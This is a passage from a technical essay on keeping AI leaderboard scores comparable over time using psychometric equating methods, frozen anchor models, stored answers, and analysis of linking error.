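This procedure is called separate calibration. The board fits each exam on its own and converts the new results to the old scale with A and B, so last year's scores don't change. The board can inspect each shared question before relying on the link, because it has two independent estimates of that question's difficulty.

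In fixed-anchor calibration, the board fits only the new exam and holds the shared questions at last year's values. This puts the new students' results directly on the old scale, and published scores again stay the same. In Briggs's simulation, this method gave the second group a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.71. But it treats last year's estimates as exact, so if last year's sample happened to make a question look too easy, that error carries over to the new scale.

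Concurrent calibration fits both exams together, treating the questions a student never saw as missing data. It estimates one difficulty for each shared question from everyone who answered it, so no conversion between scales is necessary. The fit should allow each group its own average ability. Otherwise it will tend to pull the groups' averages together, much as a penalised leaderboard fit gives unconnected groups of models the same average.

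Because a concurrent fit uses all the data, it revises old scores. Suppose the difficulty of a shared question is estimated at 0.5 from last year's answers and 0.9 from this year's, on the same scale. A joint fit with equal numbers of students from each year would give about 0.7. Last year's exam then looks slightly harder than the board thought, so the estimated abilities of the students who took it rise, by about 0.01 if the exam had 20 similar questions. That is tiny, but every question's estimated difficulty can change each time new data arrive. Arena's joint fit to all its battles also revises old scores as new data arrive.

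A board that promised students a final score will therefore prefer separate or fixed-anchor calibration, while a researcher studying a long trend may want the concurrent fit's better estimates. The researcher should still fit the exams separately first, because a concurrent fit gives each shared question a single difficulty, which can hide a change in a question's difficulty between exams.

### When two scores are interchangeable

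Scores can be on one scale without being interchangeable. Test developers call a link between exams "equating" only if it makes their scores interchangeable, and they set several requirements for both the exams and the conversion.

Both exams must measure the same thing, usually called the construct. A conversion can correct for harder algebra questions, but not for replacing algebra with geometry.

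The exams should also be equally reliable. Suppose a student's true level is 5 points below the pass mark. The student has about a 5% chance of passing an exam with a standard error of 3 points, and about a 20% chance if the standard error is 6 points. Even if the two exams have the same average and pass mark, this student should choose the less reliable one, while a student 5 points above the mark should choose the more reliable one. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, an article from the Rasch tradition, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement, which seems hard to defend when a decision depends on a cut-off.

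The example also violates equity, the requirement that students at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one exam to the other. The psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out that this is hard to meet. If one exam is harder, students bunch up at the top of the easier one or at the bottom of the harder one, so the two can't be equally reliable for everyone. Cook and Eignor quote Lord's conclusion that, strictly speaking, nobody can equate the observed scores of exams that differ in difficulty. But only exams that differ in difficulty need equating. In practice, exam boards make the versions as similar as possible and accept a small violation. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) accordingly calls equity a tenet rather than a requirement.

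Symmetry means that converting a score to the other exam and back returns the original score. Regression isn't symmetric. Suppose two exams both have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and their scores correlate at 0.8. If a student scores 70 on the first exam, the best prediction for the second is 66. Converting that 66 back gives a prediction of 62.8 on the first exam, not the original 70.

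The last requirement is population invariance: the conversion should be the same whichever group of students the board uses to estimate it. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, turned this into something a board can measure. If e(x) is the conversion of a score x for all students together, e_g(x) the conversion for subgroup g, w_g that group's share of the students, and σ_Y the standard deviation on the target exam, their measure is

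RMSD(x) = √( Σ_g w_g [e_g(x) − e(x)]² ) / σ_Y.

Suppose mathematics makes up 25% of one exam and 50% of another. Half the students average 60 in mathematics and 50 in everything else, and the other half average 50 in mathematics and 60 in everything else. The students who are stronger in mathematics average 52.5 on the first exam and 55 on the second, so a conversion from the first exam to the second that matches their averages adds 2.5 points. The other students average 57.5 and 55, so their conversion subtracts 2.5 points. All the students together average 55 on both exams, so the conversion based on everyone adds nothing and is off by 2.5 points for each group. With a standard deviation of 10, the measure is 0.25, or a quarter of a standard deviation.

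### Concordance, projection and scales across school grades

When exams don't meet these requirements, a board can still link them, but the result supports fewer conclusions. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, separates equating from four other kinds of linking, including prediction and social moderation. Social moderation relies on people's judgement of standards, much as British examiners do when they compare scripts from different boards. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, warns against believing that statistical methods can make all tests comparable.

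A concordance matches the score distributions of two different exams for a particular group of people. The best-known example links the SAT to the ACT. In an older version, which linked the ACT total to the SAT's combined verbal and mathematics score, mathematics made up 25% of the ACT score and 50% of the SAT score. The concordance tables differed between men and women and between ethnic groups, which Moses attributes largely to this difference in mathematics content. A college can use such a table to compare groups of applicants roughly, but it can't treat a converted score as the score an applicant would have got on the other exam.

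If the college wants to predict that score, it should use projection, which uses data from people who sat both exams to estimate the range of likely scores on one from a score on the other. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a student with 70 on the first exam has a predicted score of 66 on the second, with a standard error of 6. A concordance would give 70, which is too high on average. One common rule is to make a concordance only if the scores correlate at 0.866 or more, because a regression then halves the uncertainty about the other score. At 0.8, it reduces the uncertainty by only 40%. Because a projection is estimated from one group's scores, it can be inaccurate for a different group or a later year.

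Vertical scales place tests for successive school grades on a common scale. Tests for neighbouring grades share questions, which link the youngest pupils to the oldest through the grades between them. Comparing AI models from 2023 and 2026 is more like this than like equating two versions of one exam, because the oldest pupils would find the youngest pupils' test trivial. The measured improvement depends on which questions the tests share. For example, if schools teach division in grades 3 and 4, questions on division will show more growth in those grades than in grades 5 and 6.

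The unit of a vertical scale can also change from one end to the other. On several scales from the 1980s, pupils' scores varied less in higher grades, as if weaker pupils were catching up. Researchers suspected early estimation software, tests that measured several skills at once, and unequal units along the scale, but they never established the cause. Later scales have mostly not shown this shrinkage, but according to Moses, how much growth they show still depends on the statistical model and on whether the board calibrates the grades separately or together.

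## Using frozen models as anchors

An anchor is anything that evaluators keep unchanged to link two periods. A frozen model with public weights can serve as one. Its weights don't change, so it should answer a new prompt in 2026 as well as it would have in 2023.

Designs from educational testing carry over to leaderboards because the Rasch and Bradley-Terry models share a formula, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. A battle against a model rated 1250 is like a question that a model rated 1250 answers correctly half the time. But each vote also measures the opponent, so a leaderboard has a single list in which every model is both test-taker and question, whereas an exam board estimates separate lists of abilities and difficulties.

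Frozen models that answer new prompts are like students who take both exams, and frozen prompts are like questions that appear in both. But frozen prompts don't link the old and new scores by themselves. An exam question has an answer key, so a student's answer can be graded without comparing it to another student's, whereas a prompt in a pairwise comparison yields only a preference between two answers. Suppose ten models answered 500 prompts in 2023, ten newer models answered the same 500 in 2026, and judges only compared answers from the same year. Adding 300 points to every 2026 score would not change how well the scores fit the votes.

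Evaluators can keep scores comparable by storing old models' answers and having judges compare new models' answers with them. A model from any year can then be tested on whether it answers a prompt better than Vicuna-13B did in 2023, and the test stays equally difficult as long as the judging doesn't change.

| What stays fixed | Counterpart in testing | What the link assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A model, which answers new prompts | Students who take both exams | The model is as strong relative to others on the new prompts as on the old |
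| Prompts and a model's stored answers to them | Questions that appear in both exams | Judges compare answers by the same standards as before |
| Prompts only | Questions without an answer key | No link exists until judges compare old answers with new ones |

Arena's visitors type their own prompts, so stored answers are of little use there. Instead, the older models that remain in service link one year's votes to the next. They work as common test-takers, although nobody chose them for that purpose or spaced them evenly along the scale.

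### One link, step by step

Suppose three frozen models take part in two periods, and an evaluator fits each period separately:

| Frozen model | Score in period one | Score in period two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1000 | 940 | 60 |
| B | 1100 | 1030 | 70 |
| C | 1250 | 1180 | 70 |
| Average | 1117 | 1050 | 67 |

A new model scores 1500 in period two, when the frozen models score on average 67 points lower than they did in period one. The frozen models haven't changed, so the drop must come from the scale, perhaps because the fit centres the scores on a stronger pool. Adding 67 points puts the new model at 1567 on the period-one scale.

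The mean/sigma method also corrects for a change in the scale's unit. The frozen models' scores have a standard deviation of 103 in period one and 99 in period two, so one period-two point equals 1.038 period-one points. In period two, the new model scores 450 points above the frozen models' average, which converts to 467 period-one points. Adding that to the frozen models' period-one average of 1117 gives the new model a score of 1584 on the period-one scale.

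Both conversions turn the frozen models' new average of 1050 into their old average of 1117. The gap between the conversions grows by 3.8 points for every 100 points away from that average, reaching 5 points at model C's score, 17 at the new model's, and 28 at 1800. Between 940 and 1180, the conversions can be checked against the frozen models, and both land within 7 points of every old score. Above 1180, both are extrapolations.

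In this example, the gaps between the anchors favour the shift. The gap between B and C is 150 points in both periods, and only the gap between A and B changed, from 100 to 90. If noisier voting had shrunk the scale, the larger gap should have shrunk too. The mean/sigma method stretches the whole scale because of that 10-point change at the bottom of the range, and applies the stretch even to a model 320 points above the top anchor.

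The change in the unit could also be due to chance. If each frozen model's score has a standard error of 6.3 points in each period, as it would with about 3,000 near-even votes, the conversion factor of 1.038 has a standard error of 0.05. That uncertainty alone amounts to 24 points at the new model's level, while the plain shift has a standard error of only 5 points. But the shift's standard error is small only because it is calculated as if the unit stayed the same, so it leaves out any error caused by a change in the unit.

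Battles between the top models can hardly show which conversion is right, because the two conversions predict similar results. The shift implies that the period-one judges would have preferred the new model to C 86.3% of the time, and the mean/sigma method implies 87.1%. An evaluator would need those judges to decide about 7,400 battles for that difference to be twice its standard error.

Increasing the number of frozen models to twenty, spread evenly over the same range, would roughly halve the uncertainty of the mean/sigma score. Placing some closer to the new model would reduce it further, but a new leader is stronger than every earlier model, so its score must still be extrapolated. Evaluators can shorten the extrapolation by linking more often, though each link adds its own error.

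### A benchmark built on stored answers

Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) built *JP-TL-Bench* to distinguish good translations between Japanese and English from slightly better ones. The benchmark has 70 texts and stores translations of each by 20 frozen models. An AI judge compares a new model's translation of each text with all 20 stored ones, making 1,400 judgements in total. A run usually takes 10 to 30 minutes and cost about $7 at late-2025 prices.

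Lin and Lensenmayer picked the 20 anchors by hand from a pool of nearly 200 models so that the anchors' win rates would rise in steps of about 5 percentage points, from 2% to 96%. They also looked for models that translate about equally well into English and into Japanese, for the same reason that exam boards want shared questions to be a small copy of the whole exam. They didn't always succeed. The anchor Llama 3.1 8B scores 4.52 out of 10 into English and 1.40 into Japanese.

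Each new model gets its own Bradley-Terry fit, which combines its 1,400 judgements with the stored judgements between the anchors. No other new model enters the fit, so models added later can't change its score. This removes the effects of a changing pool, even when the Bradley-Terry model fits the judgements badly. A bad fit still makes the score depend on the choice of anchors, but every new model faces the same 20 anchors equally often.

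The anchors' strengths aren't completely fixed, however, because each fit estimates them again, and the new model's judgements add about a tenth to the roughly 14,000 existing ones. This is a very small-scale version of what educational testers call concurrent calibration. Holding the anchors' strengths constant during the fit would remove the remaining movement.

The published score runs from 0 to 10:

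LT = 10 / (1 + exp(−(θ − θ̄))),

where θ̄ is the average strength in the fit. That average includes the new model itself. If the new model is D above the average of the 20 anchors, it raises the overall average by D/21, and the formula uses only

D − D/21 = (20/21)D.

A model one unit above the anchors' average therefore scores 7.22 instead of 7.31, and a weak model scores slightly higher than it otherwise would.

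This does no harm when Lin and Lensenmayer compare two new models, because the same factor of 20/21 applies to both, but it does matter when they compare a new model with an anchor. The anchors' published scores imply strengths that average almost exactly zero, so they evidently come from a fit of the 20 anchors alone, without the factor. A new model with the same printed score as the strongest anchor, 9.94, would be about 44 Elo points stronger than that anchor. Leaving the new model out of the average would avoid this problem and keep the factor from changing if a later version used a different number of anchors.

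Small score differences near the top of the 0-to-10 scale correspond to large Elo differences. The two strongest anchors, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 9.94 and 9.89, and that 0.05 gap corresponds to about 106 Elo points. In the middle of the scale, two anchors with scores of 5.12 and 4.67 are only 31 Elo points apart. For translation into Japanese, two newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, both score 9.99, and rounding alone could hide a difference of up to 190 Elo points between them.

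Reporting the strengths directly would undo the compression but wouldn't make the two Gemini 3 models easier to tell apart. Translation into Japanese has 34 texts, which give each model 680 comparisons with the anchors. The Gemini 3 models win 97.3% and 97.5% of these, losing about 18 and 17. With so few losses, each score has a standard error of at least 40 Elo points. Only stronger anchors could reduce this error, and adding them would change the set that fixes the scale.

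Users can judge from the benchmark's version numbers how far to trust such comparisons. A patch, such as 1.0.1, may correct data errors or fill in missing judgements, but the anchors stay the same and scores remain comparable. A minor version, such as 1.1, may replace some anchors while keeping roughly the same scale. A major version uses a new set of anchors, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. To measure how much a minor version shifts the scale, a user could score several models under both versions and link the scores as in the three-model example.

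All these promises also depend on keeping the judge, its instructions and the code the same. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google runs and can withdraw. Replacing it would be cheap because the translations are stored. A complete set of new judgements between the anchors would cost about $66, plus $7 for each model that users want to keep on the scale. The result would still be a new scale, since the new judge might have different preferences.

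The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also one of the anchors. If it favours its own translations, that anchor becomes a little harder to beat, which affects most new models alike. If it also favours its relatives, new Gemini models get an advantage. In spot checks, bilingual speakers consistently preferred the Gemini translations too, so favouritism probably isn't the only reason for the high scores. Lin and Lensenmayer still suggest using a judge from another company to test Gemini models.

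### Which models make good anchors

Many benchmarks use only one anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of anchor affects the ranking. Five AI judges each compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, making 866,250 comparisons in total. For each judge, the researchers used each of the 22 models in turn as the anchor, ranked the models using only their results against it, and compared that ranking with the one from all pairs.

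Middling models made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B as the anchor gave a ranking that had a rank correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, so about 5 of the 231 pairs of models were in the wrong order. With OpenAI's o3 as the anchor, the correlation was 0.818 and about 21 pairs were in the wrong order. o3, which came first in the full ranking, was the worst anchor for all five judges, and with one of them the correlation fell to 0.662.

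The evidence against weak anchors is less consistent. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Llama 4 Maverick ranked as a weak model and was the second-worst anchor. With two other judges, which ranked the models differently, it was a better anchor than average. On AlpacaEval, where the researchers tested 11 models, the clear failure was the old Falcon 40B, with a correlation of 0.600 compared with 0.964 for the best anchors.

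An anchor much stronger or weaker than the other models wastes comparisons. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those verdicts provide little information about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if the two get different verdicts against the anchor. The judges distinguish slight from clear wins, so two models that both lose to o3 can still get different verdicts. Even so, only 45% of prompts were informative on average with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor by this measure.

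These rates determine how many prompts a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the informative prompts, an evaluator needs 617 informative prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3, but Arena-Hard-v2.0 has only 750.

The Bradley-Terry model leads to the same advice. The information from one battle about the gap between two models is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the stronger model's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for equal models, 0.083 at a gap of 400 points and 0.01 at a gap of 800. For the same precision, a new model therefore needs about three times as many battles against an anchor 400 points away as against an equal one, and about 25 times as many at 800 points.

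Agreement with human rankings is a weaker guide to choosing an anchor. The researchers also compared each ranking with Arena's human ranking. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations ranged from 0.324 with o3 as the anchor to 0.581 with the best anchor, while the full ranking from all pairs reached only 0.495. A single anchor uses a small part of the same judgements, so when it produces a higher correlation than the full set, luck is a likely reason. Both comparisons show clearly that o3 is a poor anchor, but the order among the better anchors is unclear.

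Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted to rank models at one moment. Their advice needs adjusting for comparisons over time, because a middling model falls behind as others improve. They point out that the best anchor moves up as the models under comparison improve, so evaluators can't choose one permanently. But linking scores over time requires an anchor that stays the same. Evaluators can do both by keeping several anchors at different levels and adding stronger ones while the old ones are still useful. A leading model is a poor anchor when it is released but may be a good one a year later, so it is worth freezing before anyone needs it.

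Comparing scores across two periods takes at least two anchors to check whether the unit has changed. In the earlier example, the new model would get 1560 with only model A as an anchor and 1570 with only B or C, but none of these anchors alone would show whether the unit had changed. Extra anchors help less with rankings within one period. Rankings based on a single randomly chosen anchor already had an average correlation of 0.92 with the full ranking. The correlation rose as the researchers added anchors and necessarily reached 1 with all 22 models, because the two rankings then used the same data.

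Evaluators can test a candidate anchor on a small sample. With ten prompts and at least eight models, the estimated share of informative prompts had a correlation above 0.91 with the share in the full data. The strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the three worst candidates.

### Leaderboards that pin a model

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, keeps one model's score fixed on its GDPval-AA leaderboard. Models carry out 220 professional tasks, such as drawing a stage plan for a touring band, and submit files. AI judges compare two models' files for the same task. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score at 1600 and estimates every other model's score relative to it.

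The company has reset this scale repeatedly. In June 2026 it set human expert performance at 1000, introduced a panel of three judges, and gave the models more time for each task. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it had anchored the scale again to make ratings more stable as new models joined. Later in September it replaced the judges with newer versions, then switched to the DeepSeek anchor and a different statistical model.

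Top scores from before and after these changes are not comparable. On 3 June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the Artificial Analysis leaderboard with 1890. In late November, a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866. The 24-point drop is not evidence that the best models got worse at professional work, because the two scores are measured from different reference points and probably in different units. Under the old rules, scores could be fairly steady. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 1777 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 29 April and 1769 five weeks later.

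The unit changed along with the origin because the new statistical model, called Crowd-BT, allows for judges' mistakes. In its standard form,

P(judge prefers i) = η σ(θ_i − θ_j) + (1 − η) σ(θ_j − θ_i),

where η is the chance that the judge's verdict is the right way round. Artificial Analysis estimates η from past judgements. If η is 0.9, Crowd-BT treats one verdict in five as a coin flip and reverses the shrinkage in the earlier coin-flip example: a model that wins 83% of its comparisons leads by 400 points instead of 272.

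Pinning one model can't prevent this, because it fixes only the origin of the scale. When Artificial Analysis also switched AA-Briefcase, another of its tests, to Crowd-BT, GPT-5.5 at medium effort stayed at 1000 but the other scores moved. The company states that "rank ordering is largely preserved" for both tests, which is a claim about order, the weakest of the three kinds of comparability.

The anchor also has to be one exact version of a model. In October 2026 DeepSeek released an update of the anchor model, which Artificial Analysis lists separately as V4.1 Flash 1017. The update scores 1746, 146 points above the anchor's fixed score of 1600. If the leaderboard had pinned whatever DeepSeek served under the old name, the update would have been fixed at 1600 and every other model would have appeared to lose 146 points.

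In some ways the human experts were a better reference than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Their finished files can't change, and people who have never heard of DeepSeek's model can understand a score relative to professional work. The new rule doesn't keep human work at 1000. One plausible reason for the change is that models had moved too far ahead. A model 600 points above the experts would win 97% of comparisons with them, so those comparisons would be of little use for measuring its strength. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is 266 points below the leader, so it would still win about 18% of comparisons between the two.

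Artificial Analysis treats AA-Briefcase scores differently when it includes them in its overall Intelligence Index. It freezes a model's score when the model joins, and converts it with

(Elo − 500) / 2000,

cutting off the result at 0 and 1. The test has a weight of 15%, so 100 Elo points are worth 0.75 points on an index that runs to 100. Freezing keeps later arrivals from changing an old model's contribution, much as separate calibration preserves last year's exam results. The price is that two models in the same index can have scores from different fits. If the frozen score of an old model was 40 points too high by today's fit, the error would stay in the index until the company reset it.

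### Exam scripts from different years

British exam boards had the idea of carrying a standard forward by comparing old work with new long before anyone stored chatbots' answers. The boards can still use last year's scripts after the students who wrote them have moved on. Examiners compare the scripts in pairs, one from each year, with the marks removed, as in the studies of different boards. Bramley also developed a faster variant in which each examiner ranks a small pack of scripts from both years, and every pair within the pack counts as a comparison.

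Tom Benton and colleagues at Cambridge Assessment later simplified the design, so that each script appears in only one pair. They relate the verdicts to the difference in marks:

log-odds that the new script wins = c + k(m_new − m_old).

A new script is as good as an old one when it has c/k fewer marks. If c is 0.3 and k is 0.1, for example, a new script with 57 marks is as good as an old one with 60. The new exam was therefore 3 marks harder, and the board should lower a grade boundary of 60 to 57. This corresponds to linking two sets of model scores by a shift.

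With 300 pairs of about equally good scripts, the standard error of that shift is about 1.2 marks, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 5 marks. That range is wide for a grade boundary, where one mark can change many students' grades. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, piloted comparative judgement in 2018 and 2019, but the boards continued to set grade boundaries mainly with statistical predictions from students' earlier results, alongside examiners' judgement of scripts.

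The most serious objection is that the two scripts answer different questions. An examiner has to decide whether a mediocre answer to a hard question is better than a good answer to an easy one. Frances Good and Michael Cresswell found in the 1980s that examiners don't allow enough for the difficulty of a paper, so they tend to be too severe on students who took the harder one. If an exam is 5 marks harder and examiners allow for only 3 of them, the boundary ends up 2 marks too high, and more comparisons would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

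Examiners may also value something other than what the marks reward. Bramley experimentally changed features of chemistry scripts while keeping their total marks the same. For example, he varied how many marks came from questions that tested real understanding of chemistry. These changes affected how good the scripts seemed to examiners. The examiners or the marking scheme might be at fault, but either way, a shift estimated from examiners' judgements needn't match one based on marks.

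Frozen models can answer new prompts, so a judge can compare their answers with a new model's answers to the same prompts. Because a hard prompt is hard for both models, the judge only has to say which answer is better. Exam boards need examiners to allow for difficulty because past students can't answer the new questions.

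## How anchors fail and how linking errors add up

A frozen model can answer new prompts only while somebody still runs it. For a hosted model, the company that owns it decides how long that is. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026 and two dated versions of GPT-4o in January. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows a similar turnover among the Claude models:

| Model | Date in the version's name | Withdrawal | Lifetime |
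|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |

An evaluator who links scores every autumn could have used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an anchor for only one link, from 2025 to 2026, and would now need a replacement. Providers' notice periods leave little time to find one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models but may give only two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days.

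Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for comparative studies. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of public access as the reason for retiring models. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make old models public again, but evaluators can't use a retired model to link scores unless they can run it.

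A provider can remove a setting while the anchor model is still available. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts a temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. An evaluator who has been running a Claude anchor at temperature 0 must either stay on an older API version or run the anchor under different conditions.

### Models that change under the same name

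Using an open-weight model as an anchor avoids the risk of withdrawal, but many evaluators use a copy hosted by a company, which can change it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, lower numerical precision and new system prompts among the possible changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each serving one model from one provider. They requested one token of output (a word or piece of a word) and the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation.

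They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. The average across all endpoints was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an anchor would have a 58% chance of changing at least once within a year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes, though at the average rate they would have had about six. So the hosted copies of open models were less stable than OpenAI's closed models, even though they look like the safest anchors.

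Nobody has confirmed these changes. Two providers declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly, and two others didn't reply. The method also can't measure how much a change matters. One of the 37 changes probably affected only how the provider converted tokens into text. A flagged anchor's rating may have moved by 30 points or not at all, and an evaluator has to run new comparisons to find out.

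The damage depends on how much the scale relies on that anchor. If a leaderboard pins one model and it becomes 30 points stronger without notice, every other model appears to lose 30 points. If the link averages eight anchors and only one changes by that much, the error is about 4 points. Running a downloaded copy of the anchor on fixed software avoids most of the risk. Where that is impractical, the operator can monitor the endpoint instead. Hourly checks of one endpoint cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, returned the probabilities the checks need.

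### Prompts that leak into training data

Fixed prompts fail differently, because once they are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The anchor models are frozen, so a leak raises only newer models' scores and looks like progress. The effect can be large. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena data added about 200 points, mostly on prompts similar to the training data rather than identical to it.

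Suppose a new model would beat an anchor 60% of the time on prompts it hasn't seen, a lead of 70 points. If it has trained on a fifth of the prompts and wins 90% of those, its overall win rate rises to 66% and its lead grows by 45 points, to 115.

Frozen models can help detect a leak because they can also answer new, unpublished prompts. If the new model leads the anchor by 115 points on the old prompts and 70 on the new ones, the cause may be a leak or a difference in the kind of prompt. Models released before the old prompts became public help separate the two explanations, because they can't have trained on those prompts. If their gaps are the same on both sets while newer models do better on the old set, a leak is more likely. With 1,000 comparisons on each set, the standard error of the 45-point difference is about 16 points, which is small enough to detect a leak of this size but not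 one half as large.

### Anchors that new models have outgrown

An anchor can stay available and unchanged and still become useless because new models almost always beat it. The reason lies in how a win rate converts into a rating gap. If a model wins with probability p, its share of wins in n comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in the share changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Multiplying the two, and then by 173.7 to convert to rating points, gives

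SE = 173.7 / √(n p(1 − p)).

For 1,000 comparisons:

| Win rate against the anchor | Gap | Expected losses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 500 | 11 |
| 90% | 382 | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 798 | 10 | 55 |

At 99%, the estimate depends on about ten losses. With five, the gap would come out at 920 points, and with fifteen at 727.

Mistaken votes make this worse. If voters click the wrong answer 1% of the time, a true win rate of 99% is observed as 98%, and the estimated gap shrinks by 120 points. At a true win rate of 75%, the same mistakes shrink it by only 5 points. More comparisons would reduce the 55-point standard error but not the 120-point bias.

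How soon this happens depends on how fast models improve. Chen and colleagues' figures for Arena imply that the typical model's score rose by about 220 points between May 2023 and August 2024. At that pace, an anchor that starts level with the typical new model falls 400 points behind in a little over two years and 800 points behind in about four and a half.

### How errors add up along a chain

The usual remedy is to link old and new models through others in between. Each step has its own error, and if the errors are independent, their squares add:

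SE_total = √(SE_1² + SE_2² + … + SE_k²).

This is why a chain of four 11-point links has an error of 22 points. Ten links would give 35.

A chain of comparisons can still be more precise than a direct comparison. Suppose two models are 800 points apart and an evaluator can run 2,000 comparisons. If all 2,000 are between those two models, the standard error of the estimated gap is 39 points. If the evaluator instead compares each model 1,000 times with a third model halfway between them, the standard error falls to 27 points, because each comparison is less lopsided. The second figure assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, so that the two gaps of 400 points add up to 800.

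These formulas cover only the noise in the votes. Anchors also disagree about the link for reasons that more votes won't remove, because a change in the prompts or the judges favours some of them over others. Educational testers call the resulting uncertainty link error. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, gives the formula for the Rasch model:

LE = τ / √I,

where I is the number of anchors and τ is the standard deviation of their individual shifts. If τ is 20 points, four anchors leave a link error of 10 and sixteen leave 5.

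The formula treats the anchors as independent, but often they aren't. PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds, links its rounds through shared questions, several of which may refer to the same text. According to the OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014), the original formula treated these questions as independent, but PISA has grouped them since 2006. Models from one company are like questions about one text. Suppose eight anchors come from two companies, τ is 20, and half of the variance in the shifts is common to each company's models. The link error is then 11 points instead of 7, and adding more models from the same two companies could not bring it below 10.

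PISA includes the link error whenever it compares years. Norway's average in mathematics was 495 in 2003 and 498 in 2009, with standard errors of 2.38 and 2.40. The link error was 1.99, so the standard error of the change was

√(2.38² + 2.40² + 1.99²) = 3.92,

and the 3-point rise could easily be chance.

Claims that progress has sped up or slowed down need even more caution, because an error in the middle score affects both of the changes being compared. Greece gained 14 points from 2003 to 2006 and 7 from 2006 to 2009. If the 2006 score was 3 points too high, the first gain is 3 points too large and the second is 3 points too small. The difference of 7 points between the gains has a standard error of 8.3, so it is weak evidence of a slowdown. The same problem arises when someone infers an acceleration in AI progress from three points on a linked scale.

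### Errors that anchors share

A link applies the same conversion to every score. As the OECD explains, a link that is 2 points too high raises every student's and every country's score by 2 points. Comparisons between countries within the year are still correct, but each country's change since the previous round is wrong by 2 points, and testing more students doesn't reduce this error. On a leaderboard, a bad link likewise preserves this year's ranking but shifts all of this year's models relative to last year's.

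Adding anchors reduces linking error only if the anchors' errors differ. Suppose voters come to prefer longer answers and all the old anchors write short ones, so every anchor falls 30 points relative to the new models. The anchors' scores relative to each other don't change, so the estimated link error is close to zero, even though every new model scores 30 points higher than it would have with the earlier voters.

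Shared errors also build up faster along a chain than independent ones. Independent errors of 5 points per link add up to 10 points over four links and 16 over ten, while a bias of 5 points in the same direction at every link adds up to 20 points over four links and 50 over ten.

### Finding the anchor that moved

If only a few anchors have moved, comparing them with the others can reveal which ones. Testing programmes check each shared question's displacement, which is the difference between its shift and the shift for the whole set. *Different Methods of Adjusting for Form Difficulty Under the Rasch Model* compares several ways to handle displaced questions, including a rule that drops any question displaced by more than 0.3 units (52 points on the Elo scale).

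In this example, eight model anchors each have about 10,000 near-even votes in both periods. The table shows how many points an evaluator would have to add to each anchor's new score to recover its old one.

| Anchor | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to add | 62 | 71 | 66 | 58 | 74 | 65 | 69 | 9 |

H stands out, perhaps because its host replaced it with a stronger version. The average of all eight is 59 points, so H's displacement is 50, which passes the 52-point rule only because H itself pulled the average down. The other seven average 66, and measured from there H's displacement is 57, which fails the rule.

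The robust z statistic avoids this problem by replacing the average with the median and the standard deviation with a multiple of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values:

z = (d − median) / (0.74 × interquartile range).

Here the median is 65.5 and the middle half runs from 60 to 70, so H has a z of −7.6. Every other anchor has a z between −1.2 and 1.2. *Use of Robust z in Detecting Unstable Items* extends the method from the Rasch model to models in which questions also differ in how sharply they separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones.

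Leaving out one anchor at a time shows how much each affects the link. The link stays between 57 and 59 points when any one of A to G is left out, but rises to 66 without H. Leaving out H also cuts the link error from 7.4 points to 2.1, and most of the remaining error is ordinary noise in the votes.

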